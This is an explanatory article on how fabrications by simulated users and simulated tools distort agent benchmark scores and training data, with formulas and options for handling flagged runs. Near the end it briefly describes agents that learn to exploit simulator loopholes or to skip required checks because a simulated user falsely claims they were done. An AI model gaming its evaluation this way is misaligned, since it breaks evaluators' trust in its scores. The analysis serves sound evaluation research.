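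Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, particularly if a person writes them to be wrong rather than plausible, so a judge's sensitivity to them is best treated as an upper limit on its sensitivity to natural errors. People could check the judge against real fabrications by reading all the conversations it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. In Chuang and colleagues' default runs, that would mean about seven conversations with a tool flag and perhaps 200 without one. Even if the readers found no fabrications among the 200, the judge could still be missing them in up to 1.5% of the conversations it passes, which is slightly more than the rate it reports.

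## What do fabrications do to the agent's score, and what should be done with affected runs?

Once a judge has flagged a run, the evaluator has to decide whether to count its result, based on how the fabrication affected the task.

A fabrication can lower the score by making the task impossible, as when the simulated tool shortens Maya Lind's refund window to 14 days.

A fabrication can also let an agent pass despite making a mistake. Suppose the agent mistakenly looks up order 7713 instead of 7731, and the simulated tool returns the record for 7731 anyway. The agent then refunds the correct order and passes, although a real database would have returned an error.

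A fabrication may also leave the score unchanged but alter what the run tests. If Maya falsely claims that another employee has already checked the refund window, a careless agent may skip the check and issue the refund. The run passes because she was entitled to the refund anyway, but it no longer shows whether the agent would have checked the window without her claim.

Help from the user can raise a score even if everything the user writes is true. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares a real coding session with a simulated replay. The real user complained that the colours on screen weren't updating, while the simulated user found a programming mistake and told the agent which calls to fix in which file. Across the study, that simulator's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did.

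### The same agent with different users

Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulated users. Its mean reward, the pass rate averaged over four domains, ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. In retail alone it ranged from 0.588 to 0.886. Each user model attempted each task only once, but if all seven were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of no more than about 6 points between the best and worst, so most of the 15-point gap is probably real.

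In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the user had broken at least one of its instructions. This figure and the range of rewards cover all user violations, not only fabrication. The judge therefore noticed a fabrication in at most 24.4% of the successes, and probably in far fewer.

When the user deviated from its goal, for example by accepting an outcome its instructions ruled out, the agent's pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average. When the user disclosed information early, it was only 4.3 points lower on average, and the median effect was a rise of 3.3 points. But in successful runs with early disclosure, the agent earned the same reward with 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions.

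These comparisons between runs with and without a violation don't prove that the violation caused the difference. Users may be more likely to abandon their goal in conversations that are already going badly. The averages also exclude groundedness, the family of criteria that covers fabrication.

A high agent reward is not a sign of a good simulated user. The agent's mean reward was 0.779 with Qwen3.6-35B as the user and 0.737 with Gemma-31B, but Qwen followed all its instructions in only 61% of runs, compared with 85% for Gemma.

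In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on 115 retail tasks varied by 9 points depending on the user model, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the difference is probably real but could be a good deal smaller than 9 points. The tasks may also have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data. As with Jain and Sandhu's results, the spread reflects every difference between the user models, of which fabrication is only one.

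Scores on other benchmarks depend less on which model plays the user. In *AppWorld-UL*, where the user is limited to a short list of prepared replies, the agent's two success measures had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points across user models. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, also found only a small spread across user models.

A more faithful simulated user can make the test easier or harder. Zheng and colleagues replaced the standard simulated user with their own more structured one and kept the agent the same. They tested six models as the simulated user. The agent's success rate rose with all six on retail tasks, in one case from 32.6% to 53.8%, but fell with four of the six on airline tasks.

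They call a success "illusory" if the user broke any rule. By this definition, 48.1–60.6% of successes were illusory with the existing simulators and 33.6% with their own. The name is too strong, because a violation may have had no effect on the result. Most of the violations weren't fabrications. With the standard simulator in retail, the judge reported hallucinations at a rate of 16.1%, compared with 44.8% for broken constraints.

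### Recalculating success without other parties' failures

*CUEing User Simulators* tries to separate the agent's performance from everyone else's. It uses 483 airline and retail conversations between real people and GPT-5.2, then repeats the tasks with simulated users. A language model attributes each failed run to the agent, the user or the environment. The adjusted success rate leaves out the last two kinds of failure:

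adjusted success = n_S / (n_S + n_A),

where n_S is the number of successes and n_A the number of failures attributed to the agent. With real people, this raises the agent's success rate from 61% to 75%.

The table compares people with several simulators. The standard simulator has no added persona. RealUserSim uses personas extracted from real chats, UserLM is a model trained to write users' messages, and CUE is the paper's own method of generating personas.

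| User | Success | Adjusted success | Share of failures attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 61% | 75% | 21% |
| Standard simulator, GPT-5.4 Mini | 70% | 81% | 29% |
| RealUserSim, GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 75% | 59% |
| CUE, GPT-5.4 Mini | 71% | 80% | 31% |
| Standard simulator, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 53% | 35% |
| CUE, Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 46% | 34% |
| UserLM | 22% | 70% | 75% |
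| RealUserSim, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30% | 77% | 84% |
| CUE, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 73% | 84% | 15% |

(The paper also gives 40% and 84% for the standard simulator with Gemini. The 40% is probably a copying error, since it matches the Llama figure down to the confidence interval. The simulator also shared 212 failures with real people, close to the 189–196 of simulators with 70–73% success and far below Llama's 347.)

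RealUserSim with GPT-5.4 Mini has exactly the same adjusted rate as people, even though its simulated users caused 59% of the failures, so a bad simulator can still produce a good adjusted score. UserLM's adjusted rate of 70% is based on only about a third of its runs, because the adjustment removes the rest. According to the paper, the adjusted rates come from separately selected samples, so they don't compare the agent on the same set of conversations.

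The adjusted rate can also never be lower than the original, because the formula removes failures that the user caused but keeps successes that the user made easier. Keeping those successes is a serious flaw if a quarter of all successes contain a user violation, as Jain and Sandhu found.

The share of failures attributed to the user may also depend on who judges them. *Lost in Simulation* attributed 62.2% of the failures in conversations with real people to the user, about three times the share in *CUEing User Simulators*. The studies used different agents, tasks and annotators, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

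A false statement by the user doesn't always excuse the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a user claims that the airline cancelled the flight, and the agent issues a refund without checking the flight's status. The paper attributes the failure to the agent, which is right, because a simple lookup would have shown that the claim was false.

### Options for a flagged run

An evaluator can keep the run and report the flag, repair the message before the other party sees it, run the conversation again, or discard the run.

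| Option | What the score measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and report | The agent together with its simulators | The simulators' errors still affect the score |
| Repair before sending | The intended task, if the repair is correct | The repair can miss errors or add new ones |
| Rerun until clean | Success in clean runs of every scenario | Cost, and a bias towards conversations that go smoothly |
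| Discard | Success in the runs that remain | The remaining runs may be easier or harder than the full test |

Repair can correct an error before it affects later turns. Gholami and colleagues rewrite faulty user messages, though mostly to improve their style. A better prompt may be enough to prevent some errors. In *BizAgentBench*, the simulated user broke the interaction protocol on 4 of 50 tasks with the original prompt and on none with a revised prompt that spelled out the order of its actions. These were errors such as approving several things at once, so the result doesn't show that a better prompt would prevent fabrication.

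Fixing one kind of error can also introduce another, as sometimes happened in *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search health-record databases. Its simulated users check and correct their own messages, but the cheaper models couldn't satisfy all the instructions at once. The benchmark reruns conversations that still contain errors. The user had omitted a condition in 41.8% of these cases and had ended the conversation too soon in 19.5%. Confirming an incorrect value belongs to a miscellaneous group that made up only 7.7%.

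Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) also rerun conversations in *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, when the simulated user fails a check. Across four agents, they regenerated 12.0% of the runs, almost always because the user had drifted from its assigned behaviour. They argue that any remaining failures are unambiguously the agent's, but judges miss some user errors, so some of those failures may still be the user's.

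### What discarding can hide

Suppose an agent succeeds in 400 of 500 runs, for a score of 80.0%. The judge flags 15 runs, of which 9 succeeded. Discarding all 15 leaves 391 successes in 485 runs, or 80.6%.

This looks like a small correction, but nobody knows how the 15 runs would have ended without the fabrications. If all of them would have failed, the agent's score should be 391/500, or 78.2%. If all of them would have succeeded, it should be 406/500, or 81.2%. For N runs with S successes, and F flagged runs of which f succeeded, the formulas are:

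score after discarding = (S − f) / (N − F)

lower bound = (S − f) / N

upper bound = (S − f + F) / N

The bounds differ by F/N, the share of runs that the judge flagged, which is 3 points in the example. Two agents whose scores differ by less than that could swap ranks depending on how the flagged runs are counted. The bounds don't include sampling error, which has a standard error of about 1.8 points here if the runs are independent. They also assume that the judge missed no fabrications. False flags only make the bounds wider than necessary.

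At the default rates Chuang and colleagues give, the judge would flag at most 2% of runs, so the bounds would be no more than 2 points apart. GPT-5 scored 8.4 points above the next agent in their robustness test, so the flagged runs couldn't reverse that order. But the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B scored only 1.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those two could swap places. Chuang and colleagues give one pair of default rates, not a pair for each agent, so readers can't calculate the bounds for any particular agent.

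With more violations, the bounds soon become too wide to be useful. If the judge flagged 24.4% of the 400 successes in the example, the lower bound would fall to about 60%.

Discarding affected runs also favours some agents over others. Suppose two equally good agents succeed in 90% of runs on 400 easy scenarios and 50% of runs on 100 hard ones, so each deserves a score of 82%. One of them asks many more questions on the hard scenarios, the simulated user invents answers, and the judge flags half of its hard runs. If half of the flagged runs succeeded, discarding them leaves 385 successes in 450 runs, and that agent's score rises to 85.6% because fewer of its hard runs count.

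Rerunning the flagged conversations would restore the original balance of easy and hard scenarios. If each scenario has several runs, an evaluator can restore that balance without rerunning anything by averaging the clean runs within each scenario and then averaging over scenarios. Neither method removes the bias within a scenario. Long, confused conversations give the simulators more chances to make something up, so the clean runs will tend to be the ones that went smoothly.

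A narrower rule for discarding runs reduces these problems. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested their company's own assistant, Fo, against several other assistants in a simulated world. They read all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user and found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. They excluded a run from the score for a criterion only if the agent failed that criterion and the wrong answer could have changed the result. The run still counted toward the other scores. An action the agent took before the wrong answer also still counted, since the answer couldn't have caused it.

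This rule removed between 1 and 10 of the 882 runs for each configuration. Keeping all the runs would have changed the trust and completion rates by at most 0.8 points, and excluding every run with any user error would have changed them by at most 2. Neither alternative changed the ranking. Reporting these comparisons is a good way to show readers that the choice of rule doesn't matter much. The rule is lopsided, though, because it excludes failures that a wrong answer may have caused but keeps successes that a wrong answer may have helped.

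*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a more specific check for omissions. For every fact the task needs, the check determines whether the user stated or confirmed the fact before the system supplied it. If Maya never gives her order number, for example, the evaluator can tell that the conversation wasn't a fair test.

For a published comparison, the best default is to keep every run and report the original score, the score after discarding affected runs, the two bounds, and each agent's flag rates. Reruns make more sense as an addition to the original results than as a replacement. If they replace the originals, an agent that provokes many fabrications gets extra, unreported attempts.

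### Tools and users need different repairs

The two labels are useful because they point to different parts of the test. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, tool hallucinations depended on the system facts and the state tracker, while user hallucinations depended on the user facts and the persona.

| | Tool hallucination | User hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| What to check in the scenario | Missing records and rules in the system facts | Missing user facts, including what the user doesn't know |
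| What else to check | The state tracker and the tool's prompt | The persona and the user's prompt |
| Repair during the run | Correct the reply and the stored state | Rewrite the message using only what the user may know |
| Longer-term remedy | Replace the tool with code | Use a model that follows its role better |

The wrong repair can damage the test. Copying the delivery date from the system facts into Maya's file would stop her from inventing one, but she could then give the agent the date it was supposed to look up.

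A tool's error may also remain in the stored state after its reply is corrected. Suppose the simulated tool invents order 7713 and the state tracker records a refund on it. Rewriting the reply won't remove that refund, so the evaluator has to restore the state from before the call and continue from there. The corrected reply also mustn't fix the agent's own mistakes. If the agent looked up the wrong order number, the tool should report that no such order exists rather than return the right order.

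### Successful runs as training data

Developers also use simulated conversations to train agents, often by keeping the successful runs and teaching the agent to imitate them. Chuang and colleagues ran each of their 157 training scenarios ten times, for a total of 1,570 runs. They kept 1,078 successful runs by the model they were training. In a second experiment, they kept 1,209 successful runs by a stronger model, GPT-5.

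The filter selects runs by goal completion alone and doesn't use the hallucination judge, so a successful run with a fabrication goes into the training data. If the default rates also hold for the training scenarios and for successful runs, up to about 22 of the 1,078 runs and 24 of the 1,209 contain a fabrication.

The agent learns how to respond to the simulators' messages but not how to write them, because the training targets are only its own tool calls and replies. If Maya falsely claims that someone has already checked the refund window, and the agent succeeds by taking her word for it, training rewards the agent for skipping the check.

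So few runs are affected that the harm is probably small. Training on GPT-5's runs raised the smaller Qwen model's score by about 12 points in the default set-up and by 15 to 18 points in two tests that used other models as simulator and judge. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one simulator's behavior, though all three tests used scenarios of the same kind.

The risk is greater with less reliable simulated users. Jain and Sandhu warn that early disclosure would reward agents for gathering less information, and Zheng and colleagues warn that agents could learn to exploit the simulator's loopholes. Neither team has trained agents on good and bad simulated users to measure the effect. Coded tools don't solve this problem by themselves. *WRIT* (2026) generates training conversations in an environment that runs real code. It keeps the conversations with the correct outcome, but the simulated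 user may still have fabricated something in them.

Discarding flagged runs is easier to justify in training than in a test, because training doesn't require an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate and losing 2% of the examples does little harm. Chuang and colleagues split each run into separate steps before training, so they could keep the steps of a flagged run that come before the fabrication and drop those after it.

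Failed runs are worth checking too. If the simulated tool gives Maya a 14-day window and the agent correctly refuses her refund, a filter that keeps only successful runs discards a good example. In reinforcement learning, where the agent also learns from low rewards, the same run would discourage it from following the rules.
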